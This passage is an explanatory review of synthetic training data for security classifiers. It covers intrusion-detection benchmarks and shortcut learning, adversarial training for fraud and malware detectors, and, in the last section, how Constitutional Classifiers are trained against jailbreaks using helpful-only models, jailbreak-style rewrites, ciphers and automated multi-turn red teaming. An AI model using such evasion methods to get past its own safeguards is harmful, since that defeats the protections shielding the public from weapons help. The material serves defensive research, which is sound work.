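NSL-KDD is a 2009 revision of the KDD Cup data that removed duplicate records but kept the same simulated traffic. Only 53% of its records are harmless, compared with 97% in the test portion of UGR'16, which researchers recorded at a Spanish internet provider. Even so, Chou and Jiang found 30 papers that evaluated methods on NSL-KDD.

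In 2010 Sommer and Paxson asked why so few network operators used machine learning after years of excellent published results. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) summarise their argument in *Network Intrusion Datasets*: errors in this field have unusually serious consequences, traffic varies enormously, alarms are hard to explain, and good benchmark data is lacking. Each network also has its own users and layout, so the same attack leaves different traces on different networks. Goldschmidt and Chudá surveyed 89 public datasets and doubt that data scarcity is still the main problem, but most of those datasets also come from test networks.

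The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity built CIC-IDS2017 as a more modern benchmark. It contains over 40 GB of traffic from five days and includes 14 types of attack, according to *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022). Many of its faults came from the processing of that traffic. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) lists duplicated features, miscalculated features and misidentified protocols, and traces them to CICFlowMeter, the program that converted the packets into flows. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) reports that other researchers found mislabelled port scans and duplicated traffic.

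Engelen and colleagues released corrected data, and Lanvin and colleagues showed that the errors substantially changed reported detection performance. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) started from the corrected version and also removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. That left 1.43 million harmless flows but only 7,695 port scans and 6,933 brute-force attempts. Even the corrected flows differ from those a company's own equipment would record, because CICFlowMeter does not cut off long connections in the standard way, as *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) explains.

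Researchers still use both benchmarks. *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports 98.7% accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 and 98.2% on NSL-KDD, and treats the small gap as evidence that the model generalises. High scores on two benchmarks are weak evidence of generalisation unless the researchers train the model on one and test it on the other.

### Testing on a different network

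In *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Layeghy and Portmann (2022) trained seven models on one dataset and tested them on others, using four datasets with the same 43 features. Four of the models learned from labelled attacks, and three learned only what harmless traffic looks like. None of the seven generalised across all four datasets. The average F1 of the models that learned from attacks fell from about 88% on the dataset they trained on to about 32% on the others.

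The F1 scores of models trained only on harmless traffic fell 28 points, from about 70% to 42%, and Layeghy and Portmann conclude that such models generalise better. But they tested these models on balanced data, where a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 67%, so the models showed little skill even before the drop.

Differences in the share of attacks also distort comparisons between datasets. One tree-based model scored 94.8% when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on BoT-IoT, but only 4.9% when the datasets were swapped. Layeghy and Portmann take this as a sign that transfer is strongly asymmetric. However, attacks make up 99.6% of BoT-IoT and 4% of UNSW-NB15, so flagging everything would score 99.8% on BoT-IoT and 7.7% on UNSW-NB15.

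Magán-Carrión and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest on one of three datasets: NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 or UGR'16. The average ROC-AUC was 0.905 on the training dataset and 0.533 on the other two, where guessing gives 0.5. They report an average accuracy loss of 67.7%. They seem to have calculated each loss as a share of the lower score, since their largest loss is 116.6% and a score can't fall by more than 100% of its original value. As a share of the original score, the fall from 0.905 to 0.533 is about 41%.

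Some of that fall may come from how they made the datasets comparable. They replaced batches of flows with counts, and in one version a batch held about 395,000 flows in UGR'16 but only 14 in NSL-KDD.

Three studies from 2026 repeated the test with newer datasets or models. In May, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) moved random forests between UNSW-NB15 and a dataset of traffic from connected devices (*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*). In July, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) tested four models small enough for industrial equipment (*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*). Atif and Ali (2026) compared XGBoost with a small fine-tuned language model (*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*). The table gives the results of all three studies, using only XGBoost's for the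 last.

| Study | Training data | Test data | Measure | Score on training network | Score on other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | UNSW-NB15 | TON_IoT | Accuracy | 95.1% | 38.1% |
| Hossain and colleagues | TON_IoT | UNSW-NB15 | Accuracy | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| Hakim and colleagues | Edge-IIoTset | Gotham | F1 | 0.97 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Hakim and colleagues | Edge-IIoTset | WUSTL-IIoT | F1 | 0.97 | 0.09–0.13 |
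| Atif and Ali | UNSW-NB15 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | F1 | 0.997 | 0.81 |
| Atif and Ali | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | UNSW-NB15 | F1 | 0.978 | 0.07 |

Hossain and colleagues probably overstate how much performance their models lose on a new network. They gave the models every feature when testing on the training network, but only the seven features shared by both datasets when testing on the other. Their logistic regression was 77.8% accurate on TON_IoT, but this doesn't show that it transferred well, because it flagged nearly every record and about 78% of the records were attacks.

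The 0.81 in Atif and Ali's study is the best result in the table, but XGBoost still flagged 27% of harmless flows, which would overwhelm analysts with false alarms when attacks are rare. The language model did worse, flagging 78%. Atif and Ali also chose the features by comparing results on the test network, so the 0.81 is probably too high. The recent work therefore confirms the older finding and adds better evidence about the cause, but newer models have not solved the problem.

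### How a classifier learns the simulator

An operating system sets the starting TTL of the packets it sends, commonly 64 on Linux and Mac and 128 on Windows. The value on arrival depends on the sender's operating system and the number of routers the packet passed through, regardless of what the sender is doing. In a test network, a few machines often launch all the attacks, so the attack packets share the same values.

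Suppose a builder records 1,000 attack flows from a Linux machine and 9,000 harmless flows from Windows machines. Every machine is two routers away, so every attack arrives with a TTL of 62 and every harmless flow with 126. The builder also records how many connections the sender opens per minute, which tends to be higher for attacks but overlaps between the two classes. A decision tree chooses the split that best separates the classes, and "TTL below 94" separates them perfectly, so the tree never uses the connection rate. It also scores 100% on held-out flows from the same test network.

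The builder then installs the tree on an office network where 60% of harmless flows and 60% of attacks come from systems with a starting TTL of 64. The tree flags 60% of each, so it does no better than flagging flows at random.

Feature attributions can expose this before deployment. SHAP, a common method, assigns each feature a share of the difference between a flow's score and the average score. It adds the features one at a time, measures how much each changes the expected score, and averages those changes over every possible order.

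The tree in the example gives attacks a score of 1 and harmless flows 0, so the average is 0.1. An attack scores 0.9 above that, which is the amount to divide between the features. If TTL comes first, the expected score rises from 0.1 to 1, and the connection rate adds nothing. If the connection rate comes first, the expected score stays at 0.1 because the tree doesn't use that feature, and TTL then adds 0.9. TTL gets 0.9 in either order, and the connection rate gets 0. An attacker could change the TTL by using a Windows machine, without changing the attack, so the builder should not trust this classifier.

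Layeghy and Portmann found a real case almost as simple. When they trained a tree-based model on BoT-IoT and tested it on another dataset, only the maximum TTL had a nonzero attribution.

Attributions show that a model relies on a feature, but not whether that reliance is safe. Hakim and colleagues checked this by comparing networks. Their decision tree relied most on whether a flow lacked a destination port. In the training dataset, 40.5% of attack traffic lacked one, compared with only 0.42% and 0.09% in the two test datasets.

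A classifier can also use the recording schedule as a shortcut. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, examined a new dataset whose creators had recorded each type of attack in its own time window. A tree-based model that used only the flows' behaviour caught 36% of ARP spoofing, in which an attacker reroutes local traffic through their own machine. When Roy and Minu added timestamps, it caught 99.5%. The timestamps would not help it detect real attacks, which can come at any time.

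### The case for simulation

The builder of a simulation can label its traffic almost exactly, because they know when each attack started and which machine launched it. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that with real traffic, even experts struggle to tell what was an attack, and different detectors can contradict one another. Some labels in CIC-IDS2017 were still wrong, but researchers could correct many of them because they had the original packets.

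A simulated dataset also doesn't expose real users, so its creators can share it and others can repeat a test on the same attacks. MIT Lincoln Laboratory used its recordings for the first formal, repeatable evaluations of intrusion detectors. Before those, developers had little shared basis for comparing their systems' detection and false alarm rates.

The third advantage is that a builder can run a published attack tool before anyone uses it against the network, which SMOTE cannot do. Some attacks also leave traces that do not depend on incidental details of the simulation. Roy and Minu removed addresses, ports, timestamps and protocol details, and tested models on recording sessions left out of training. Tree-based models still detected over 99.8% of flooding attacks, network scans and database injection attacks. However, the test sessions came from the same network and, excluding ARP spoofing,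 one machine had sent 99.5% of the attack flows, so the result is weak evidence that the models would detect other attackers using the same methods.

Running an attack tool also doesn't guarantee a realistic attack. Goldschmidt and Chudá cite work by Catillo and colleagues, who found that many flooding attacks in public datasets were too inefficient to achieve their purpose or relied on unrealistic server settings.

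### What a builder can do

One remedy is to combine datasets, so that no single simulator's artifacts appear throughout the training data. Magán-Carrión and colleagues merged their three datasets and retrained their models. The table shows the ROC-AUC of their random forests for port scans.

| Training data | Tested on UGR'16 | Tested on UNSW-NB15 | Tested on NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.997 | 0.911 | 0.707 |
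| All three merged | 0.991 | 0.780 | 0.607 |
| Better of the other two | 0.398 | 0.562 | 0.562 |

Training on the merged data worked much better than training on data from a different network, though worse than training on data from the network being tested. But every test dataset had contributed to the merged training data, so the experiment does not show how the models would do on a fourth network.

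Merging may also have created a new shortcut. The logistic regression's ROC-AUC for recognising harmless traffic was 0.997 on the merged data, but only 0.974, 0.822 and 0.780 within the three sources. A combined score above all three suggests that the model partly recognised which dataset a record came from, which helps if some datasets contain a larger share of attacks. A builder can check for this by training without one source and then testing on that source.

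Adding real background traffic to a simulation removes some of its artificial regularity. When Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the DARPA simulation, five detection algorithms caught fewer attacks, but the reasons for the detections were more plausible. The lower detection rate was probably a more accurate measure of the algorithms' performance.

The background traffic should come from the network that the classifier will protect. UGR'16 contains real traffic, yet logistic regressions trained on it had ROC-AUCs between 0.48 and 0.50 on the other two datasets. If all the harmless traffic is real and all the attacks come from a laboratory, the classifier can also learn to distinguish real traffic from laboratory traffic instead of detecting attacks. A builder can reduce this risk by launching attacks from several kinds of machine and sending harmless traffic from those machines too.

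Adding labelled traffic from the new network to the training data can help further, but not reliably. When Hakim and colleagues added about 14,800 labelled records from one test network, their decision tree's F1 on that network rose from 0.17 to 0.64. One of their neural networks did not improve with any amount of new data they tried.

The remaining remedy is to remove features that reveal the simulator. Atif and Ali identified suspect features by testing how well each one could separate the classes by itself, then removed them in stages. At each stage, they trained XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 and tested it on CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

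| Features removed | F1 on training network | F1 on other network |
|---|---|---|
| TTL | 0.997 | 0.05 |
| TTL and packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.03 |
| TTL, packet lengths, and some connection flags and window sizes | 0.997 | 0.81 |

Removing TTL alone was not enough, presumably because other features still identified the machines. The score on the training network barely changed, so a builder who tested only there could not have known which version would transfer. The removal did not help in the opposite direction, where XGBoost did no better than chance.

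Making a feature coarser may not stop a model from relying on it. Hakim and colleagues replaced exact port numbers with four broad categories to prevent their models from memorising ports, but the models relied on the categories instead.

Removing features can also make the classifier miss some attacks. Roy and Minu's dataset included DNS beaconing, in which malware contacts its controller through lookups of website names. The tree-based models caught 28% of it with all the features except timestamps. They caught none without addresses, ports and protocol details, because a single lookup by malware looks like any other. Roy and Minu suggest analysing many flows together but did not test this.

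## Generating attacks against the detector: adversarial examples and learned generators

A test network can reproduce only the attacks someone chooses to run on it. To create attacks nobody has observed, builders can alter known attacks until the current detector misses them, then train the detector on the altered versions. They can also train a generator, a model that learns what known attacks look like, and draw new examples from it. Tax and colleagues point out that fraudsters adapt to the decisions of the system that blocks them, so altering attacks imitates real behaviour.

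### A toy fraud detector

Suppose a bank scores each payment with this formula and flags every score above zero:

score = 0.02 × amount + 1.5 × new device − 4

The amount is in euros, and "new device" is 1 if the customer has never used the device and 0 otherwise. A €300 payment from a new device scores 6 + 1.5 − 4 = 3.5, so the bank flags it. A €100 payment from the same device scores −0.5 and passes. A thief who wants €300 can therefore make three payments of €100.

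Even if the bank labeled the three small payments as fraud and retrained, the detector could not separate the thief from a customer who makes a €100 payment from a new phone, because both produce the same two feature values. To catch the thief, retraining would have to lower the limit for new devices from €125 to below €100, and the bank would then flag many genuine purchases.

The detector needs a new feature as well as more data. One candidate is the total a card has spent in the past 24 hours. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (Sajja, 2026) includes this total in a list of common fraud rules. If the bank replaces the amount with this total and keeps the weights, the thief's first payment still scores −0.5. The second brings the total to €200 and scores 1.5, so the thief gets €100 instead of €300. A customer who makes a single €100 purchase still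 passes.

Some defences add features automatically. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, describes one that combines existing features into new yes-or-no features, chosen so that unaltered records always fit a fixed pattern. An altered record is likely to break the pattern unless the attacker knows about the pattern.

### Adversarial training

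Adversarial training builds the search for missed attacks into the training itself. It solves a min-max problem:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *x′* in Δ(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) ]

Here *f* is the classifier with parameters *θ*, *x* is a training example with label *y*, and *L* is the penalty for an error. E is the average over the training data. The permitted set, Δ(*x*), contains every altered version of *x* that the builder allows. Training alternates between the two parts of the formula.

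1. For each example in a batch, search the permitted set for the version that the current classifier gets most wrong.
2. Adjust the parameters to reduce the penalty on those versions.
3. Repeat with the new classifier, which may have different weaknesses.

For neural networks, the usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates how a small change in each feature would affect the penalty, moves the features slightly in the direction that raises it, returns the result to the permitted set if it has left, and repeats. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, estimate that training with PGD takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training. Generating altered attacks once, adding them to the training set and retraining takes less computation and also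 works for decision trees.

The permitted set determines what the classifier becomes robust to. Suppose the bank trains its original detector against thieves who can reduce a payment by up to €50. The worst version of any fraud has the full reduction, which lowers its score by 0.02 × 50 = 1, so training pushes every known fraud towards a score above 1. The €300 fraud already scores 3.5, so training on it changes the detector little. If thieves can reduce a payment by up to €200, the worst version of the same fraud is a €100 payment, and training pushes the detector to flag it, along with genuine payments like it. Both permitted sets contain only single payments, so neither trains the detector to recognise that three payments might belong together.

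### Feasible changes

A builder also has to exclude changes that no attacker could make. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish changes to feature values from changes to the real object, such as a program. A malware detector takes as input numbers computed from a program, and that computation usually cannot be reversed. A search may therefore find numbers that fool the detector but match no working program. Changing the program to alter one number also tends to alter others.

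Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a realistic attack.

- Available transformations: the attacker is able to make the change.
- Preserved semantics: the altered attack still achieves its purpose.
- Plausibility: it looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: it survives any filtering or clean-up before the classifier runs.

Splitting the €300 payment meets the first three conditions. The thief chooses the amounts and still receives €300, and each payment looks ordinary. Splitting would fail the fourth condition if the bank merged repeated payments before scoring them.

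Now suppose the detector also used the account's age. A search over feature values might lower the score by changing a new account's age to ten years, but a thief cannot make that change because the bank records the opening date. Training on such examples would make the detector give less weight to a useful signal in order to stop an impossible attack. A thief can take over somebody else's old account, but the builder should represent that separate attack family with examples of takeovers.

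An attack can meet all four conditions and still evade detectors often and with little effort. Pierazzi and colleagues designed such an attack and tested it on a collection of 170,000 Android apps. It evaded a leading malware detector and a hardened version of that detector, taking a few minutes per app on average.

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attack's success depends on when the constraints are applied. They attacked a neural network with PGD on several financial datasets and counted the altered records that were valid and changed the network's decision. The table gives averages over three runs.

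| Handling of constraints | Loan applications | Online payments |
|---|---|---|
| Discard invalid records afterwards | 3.7 | 0 |
| Repair the record after every step | 2,071 | 93.7 |
| Repair, and change only features the attacker controls | 2,832 | 4.3 |

Repairing a loan record meant recalculating the monthly instalment from the amount, interest rate and term. Repairing a payment record meant restoring a single value where the search had produced a mixture, such as a card that was part Visa and part Mastercard. A builder who discarded invalid records instead of repairing them would have almost nothing to train on and might wrongly conclude that the detector was safe. The last row shows why the attacker's control over features matters separately. In the payment data, the most informative features were largely ones a fraudster cannot change. The counts include any changed decision, so some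 may be good loans that the attack made look bad, which would not help a fraudster.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) found that enforcing constraints during the search added little time to attacks that use only the detector's decisions.

Zeng and colleagues then trained the network on altered records. Against the constrained attack, its PR-AUC rose from 0.105 to 0.316 on loans, from 0.412 to 0.453 on online payments, and from 0.501 to 0.577 on simulated card payments. It fell from 0.598 to 0.580 on the public card data, but each test set there contained only about ten frauds, too few to support a conclusion. That dataset's columns are also anonymised, so it was impossible to tell which changes were feasible. In all four cases, the same method generated the training and test attacks.

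### When unrealistic examples are enough

Feasible examples can be slow to generate. Dyrmishi and colleagues needed 45 seconds to produce one altered Windows malware file that still ran, compared with 0.002 seconds for a PGD example that only changed feature values. They tested in three domains whether the faster examples could replace the realistic ones.

For text, the unrealistic examples contained misspellings and the realistic ones used synonyms. For traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the unrealistic examples came from PGD and the realistic ones from FENCE, which keeps related traffic features consistent. For malware, the unrealistic examples again came from PGD, and the realistic ones came from AIMED, which modifies the file and checks that it still works. The table shows the share of realistic altered examples that each detector classified correctly.

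| Domain | Ordinary training | Unrealistic examples added | Realistic examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 18% | 28% | 45% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76% | 77% | 95% |

The easily generated examples were enough for botnets, helped somewhat with text and did almost nothing for malware. In the last column, the tweet detector was tested on a different synonym-swapping program from the one used to train it, but the botnet and malware detectors each faced the same generator in training and testing, which favours them.

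Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing how each attack changed the examples. In the botnet data, PGD and FENCE moved examples in nearly the same direction and mostly altered the same feature, a count of bytes sent. In the malware data, the directions differed, and AIMED moved examples much further. A third method that respected known constraints on the malware features did not help either, because it altered only a small group of features, while AIMED altered hundreds. Quadrupling the number of unrealistic malware examples made no difference.

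A builder can therefore produce a small batch of realistic attacks first and check whether a method that takes less computation changes the same features by similar amounts. The botnet result should be read with some caution, because FENCE also works on feature values, and Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no attack that modified real botnet traffic.

### Tests against a different generator

A detector may learn to recognise patterns specific to the generator instead of the attack. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested this on loan applications, altering only features that an applicant could plausibly influence, such as stated income. Besides PGD, they used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, and random noise, which pushes some features to their highest or lowest value. The table gives the ROC-AUC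 of one of their models, a transformer.

| Altered examples in training | Unaltered test data | PGD | DeepFool | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Random noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training on PGD attacks helped against DeepFool, which also uses gradients, but not against random noise. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most even protection, though the mixture included every attack in the test.

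The model trained on PGD also scored higher on altered applications (0.976) than on unaltered ones (0.902). Resistance to manipulation would at best restore the original score. Niewzwaag and colleagues attribute the higher score to the fixed size of PGD's changes, which the model learned to recognise. Only applications from borrowers who later defaulted contained those changes, so the changes revealed the label, much as the TTL did in simulated network traffic. An applicant who exaggerated their income by some other amount would not produce the same pattern.

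McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, ran a similar comparison on seven Android malware detectors. Their two attack programs choose from the same list of modifications, all of which leave the malware working. APG greedily picks the modification that helps most, while REPLICANT learns a strategy by trial and error. The table shows how much malware evaded the detectors when the attacker had full access to them.

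| Detector trained against | Evasion by REPLICANT | Evasion by APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training against REPLICANT protected detectors better than training against APG, even when the attacks came from APG. McFadden and colleagues credit the variety of REPLICANT's examples, since APG tends to repeat a few modifications. These results are averages, and one detector still missed 51% of APG's malware after training against REPLICANT.

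The protection depended on the defender knowing which modifications the attacker could make. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors with only half of the modifications. REPLICANT evaded them 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, and 91.3% of the time when it had the full list. Even varied, feasible examples therefore did little against modifications left out of training, and a builder cannot know every change a real attacker will discover.

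### The cost on ordinary data

Training against REPLICANT lowered the detectors' average F1 on ordinary apps in the first month from 80.4% to 74.8%. The drop varied widely between detectors. A random forest fell from 83.3% to 81.8%, while one support vector machine fell from 78.7% to 60.8%.

The same detectors were also tested on malware that real attackers released over the following three years. Their time-averaged F1 over that period rose from 26.7% to 29.5%, and four of the seven improved. Generated variants may therefore help a little with later real malware, but all the detectors still performed poorly without retraining.

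Training a detector against a larger set of permitted changes tends to reduce its accuracy on unaltered inputs more. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports on Magika, a model in such a system, which the researchers trained against attackers who could change a limited number of bytes in a file. When the limit was 10 bytes, accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97%, which means 200,000 more errors on 10 million files. When the limit was 15, accuracy fell below 90%. The training helped against changes of about 5 bytes, but attacks that changed more bytes still succeeded.

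Losses elsewhere were smaller. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that realistic examples raised accuracy on ordinary Windows files from 90.6% to 91.2%, but lowered it on tweets from 81.0% to 78.5%. For the Neris botnet, ROC-AUC fell from 0.975 to 0.966 with realistic examples and to 0.973 with unrealistic ones. These scores do not show whether the new detectors flagged more harmless traffic at a given threshold.

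### Generators that learn from known attacks

In the other approach, the builder fits a generator to the known attacks and samples as many new ones as needed. This does not require a detector to attack. Intharah and colleagues exclude such methods from the SMOTE family because the methods sample from a learned distribution instead of interpolating between attacks. Three generator designs are common for payment and network records.

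A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into records, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those records from real attacks. Training them against each other improves both. A GAN can collapse, meaning that the generator keeps producing the same few records that the discriminator classifies as real.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that turns each attack into a range of short numerical codes and a decoder that turns a code back into a record. Training penalises poor reconstructions and keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve. To create an attack, the builder draws a code from that curve and decodes it. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a survey, lists rare attack classes among the main uses of VAEs. VAEs tend to smooth out sharp differences in the data.

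A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, it mixes each attack with random noise:

noisy record = √*a* × original + √(1 − *a*) × noise

The value of *a* falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over several hundred steps. At *a* = 0.64, the noisy version is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. A neural network learns to estimate the original from the noisy version. To generate an attack, the builder starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. In *Latent Diffusion for Internet of Things Attack Data Generation in Intrusion Detection*, Sánchez-Carballo, Melgarejo-Meseguer and Rojo-Álvarez (2026) first compressed the records with an autoencoder, which made sampling three to five times faster.

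### Why a generator cannot supply a missing family

Suppose a bank trains a GAN, a VAE or a diffusion model on 50 known frauds, all payments made with stolen cards. Each model learns by imitating those 50. A GAN's discriminator learns to classify anything unlike them as fake, a VAE learns to rebuild only them, and a diffusion model learns to turn noise into records that resemble them.

A second bank might have the same 50 recorded frauds, while criminals are also persuading its customers to transfer money to them and nobody has noticed. A generator fitted there would produce the same examples as the first bank's, apart from random variation, because it was trained on the same data. Its output cannot contain information about a fraud that is absent from the 50. Like Sakho and colleagues' variant of SMOTE, a generator can produce records outside the region enclosed by the known attacks, but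 nothing in its training indicates whether those records are frauds or ordinary payments.

Drawing more samples from the generator does not help. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection through Transformer-Enhanced GAN Oversampling* (2025) describes a GAN trained on the known card frauds and used to generate 5,000 more. The new records may smooth the classifier's boundary around the known frauds, but they contain no further observations of what fraudsters do. The paper also notes that CTGAN, a widely used GAN for tables, performs badly when the rare class is very small, and 50 attacks is very few for any of these models.

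### Results with generated attacks

The evidence is more favourable when a builder has thousands of real attacks. Sánchez-Carballo and colleagues trained XGBoost on traffic from connected devices, with 200,000 harmless records and 20,000 in the smallest attack class. Adding enough generated traffic to close half the gap between the classes raised the average F1 for the two smallest attack classes from 0.82 to 0.88, and was more effective than closing the whole gap.

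All the test records were observed traffic, but they came from the same attack classes as the training data. The comparison also used a fixed decision rule and did not include class weights, so some of the gain may come from a shift in the threshold, as it often does with SMOTE. A generator trained on laboratory records also copies any unrealistic attacks among them, such as the ineffective floods that Goldschmidt and Chudá describe.

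Generators can miss part of an attack even when the attack is known. Sánchez-Carballo and colleagues generated records of one type of flooding attack, but only 40% of the real records fell within the region the generated ones covered. For a botnet attack, CTGAN produced near-identical records, which a simple classifier could distinguish from real traffic almost perfectly.

Training on generated records can also increase false alarms. *Comparative Evaluation of VAE, GAN, and SMOTE for Tor Detection* (2026) covers classifiers that recognise traffic from Tor, an anonymity network. A random forest trained on VAE output had a false positive rate of 2.3%, about twice the rate with real training data. The rate was 3.6% after training on GAN output.

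Most table generators also create each payment independently, so they do not reproduce patterns that span several payments. This weakness directly affects the toy detector. Sajja proves that such generators cannot recreate the clusters of accounts that share a device, or the runs of short gaps between a card's payments in a burst of fraud.

Sajja also compared the output of four generators with real fraud data. On measures of timing and of how often common fraud rules fire, the output differed from the real data 24 to 39 times as much as two random halves of the real data differed from each other. Such ratios can exaggerate the gap, because two halves of a large dataset are nearly identical, but some absolute differences were also large. For example, the share of fraudulent cards with more than three payments in an hour was 36 percentage points lower in CTGAN's output than in the real data.

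An ordinary test of the classifier may not reveal this. CTGAN was the worst of the four generators at reproducing shared devices, but a classifier trained on its output had the second-best ROC-AUC on real data, 0.798. If the bank adds the 24-hour total to its detector, it therefore needs generated sequences of payments, in which the total builds up as it would for a real thief.

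## Generating harmful conversations from a written policy

A generator fitted to 50 known frauds has information only about those kinds of fraud, while a large language model's training text describes many crimes and attacks. A builder can describe a type of misuse in one sentence and have the model write hundreds of examples, even if nobody has recorded a real case. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the best-documented use of this method, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping users make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

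Claude's training makes it refuse most such requests when users ask openly, so the classifiers mainly defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a novice whose jailbreak worked on only one question would soon get stuck.

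A harmful conversation has a subject, such as how to obtain a restricted chemical, and a form, such as a direct question, a role-play or a coded message. A classifier can miss an attack if either is unfamiliar. This method takes the subjects from the written policy and varies the form in later steps.

### Writing the rules

The builder starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what the classifier should block and what it should allow. In the constitution that Sharma and colleagues published for chemical weapons, the rules on harmful content cover acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising any Schedule 1 chemical, as well as evading export controls and suppliers' checks. Schedule 1 is the Chemical Weapons Convention's category for substances with few peaceful uses.

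The harmless rules fall into three groups.

- Harmless chemistry includes school laboratory work, soap, batteries and food preservation.
- Harm unrelated to chemical weapons includes phishing and counterfeiting. This classifier should let such requests through, because its only job is to catch chemical weapons.
- Harmless requests on other subjects include gardening advice and workout plans.

A few rules in the last group, such as developing release systems for a computer program or scaling up agricultural production, are worded like the harmful ones. Examples written from these rules presumably stop the classifier from treating a phrase like "release system" as a sign of a weapon.

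The rules largely determine which subjects the training data covers. Because each rule names a broad category, the model can fill in specific requests that the rule's author never thought of. But if a subject falls outside every rule that defines harmful content, the model writes no harmful examples of it. If the author puts a subject under the wrong heading, every example of it written from that rule has the wrong label.

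### Turning rules into conversations

Ordinary Claude would refuse to write most of the harmful examples, so Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. This avoids the paradox Deshpande and colleagues describe, in which safer models produce less material for training safety classifiers.

The helpful-only model first writes queries for each category in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless replies to them. A second model removes refusals. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, and labelling those refusals as harmful replies would teach the classifier to treat refusing as a sign of harm. Sharma and colleagues also recommend removing off-topic replies. The labels come from the rules, so nobody has to read and label each conversation, but their accuracy depends on how well the model follows the rules.

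The team used the data to train two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's messages. The output classifier reads Claude's reply as Claude writes it, and stops the reply when the score passes a threshold. Both started from a language model without safety training. Starting from a safety-trained model gave worse results, probably because it had already learned other criteria for harm. It might treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, for example, when the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

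### Varying the form

Attackers who expect a refusal often disguise their requests, so plainly worded examples are not enough. Sharma and colleagues translated the synthetic conversations into other languages, paraphrased them, varied the operator's opening instructions, and rewrote requests in the style of known jailbreaks. These changes leave the meaning intact, so each new version keeps the label of the original.

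They also combined the transformations, which produces variety quickly. Ten transformations give ten altered versions of a query, and applying two different ones in sequence gives another 90. But every version uses methods from the builder's list. McFadden and colleagues found the same limit with Android malware, where training on half of the possible modifications gave little protection against attackers who could use all of them.

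The team trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up coded communication with Claude, regardless of the message's content, instead of trying to list every cipher. This broad rule can cover ciphers that nobody has invented yet, but it also blocks people who want to play with ciphers for fun.

### Adding automated red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before real adversaries do. Sharma and colleagues automated some of their red teaming by giving a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asking for new ones. The model outlined a long conversation in stages, then wrote out each stage. Attacks that succeeded against a target system became examples for the next round. This method can produce gradual, multi-turn attacks, which are hard to create by rewording a single message. The forbidden questions still came from the earlier synthetic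 data, so the new forms of attack didn't cover any new subjects.

Many attacks that seemed to succeed had not obtained an answer to the forbidden question. Training on them made the classifiers worse, because these loosely related conversations only added noise. The team therefore compared each reply with a helpful-only model's direct answer to the same question, and kept an attack only if the two overlapped enough.

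The team balanced these attacks with a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. This material generally made up less than 2% of the training examples when the team used it. It helped their prototype, but they left it out of a later chemical-weapons system because some of the supposedly harmless questions were too close to what the rules define as harmful. Most of the variety in the training data therefore came from the rules and the transformations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still lists automated red teaming as a way to improve future training data.

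### Why harmless examples matter as much

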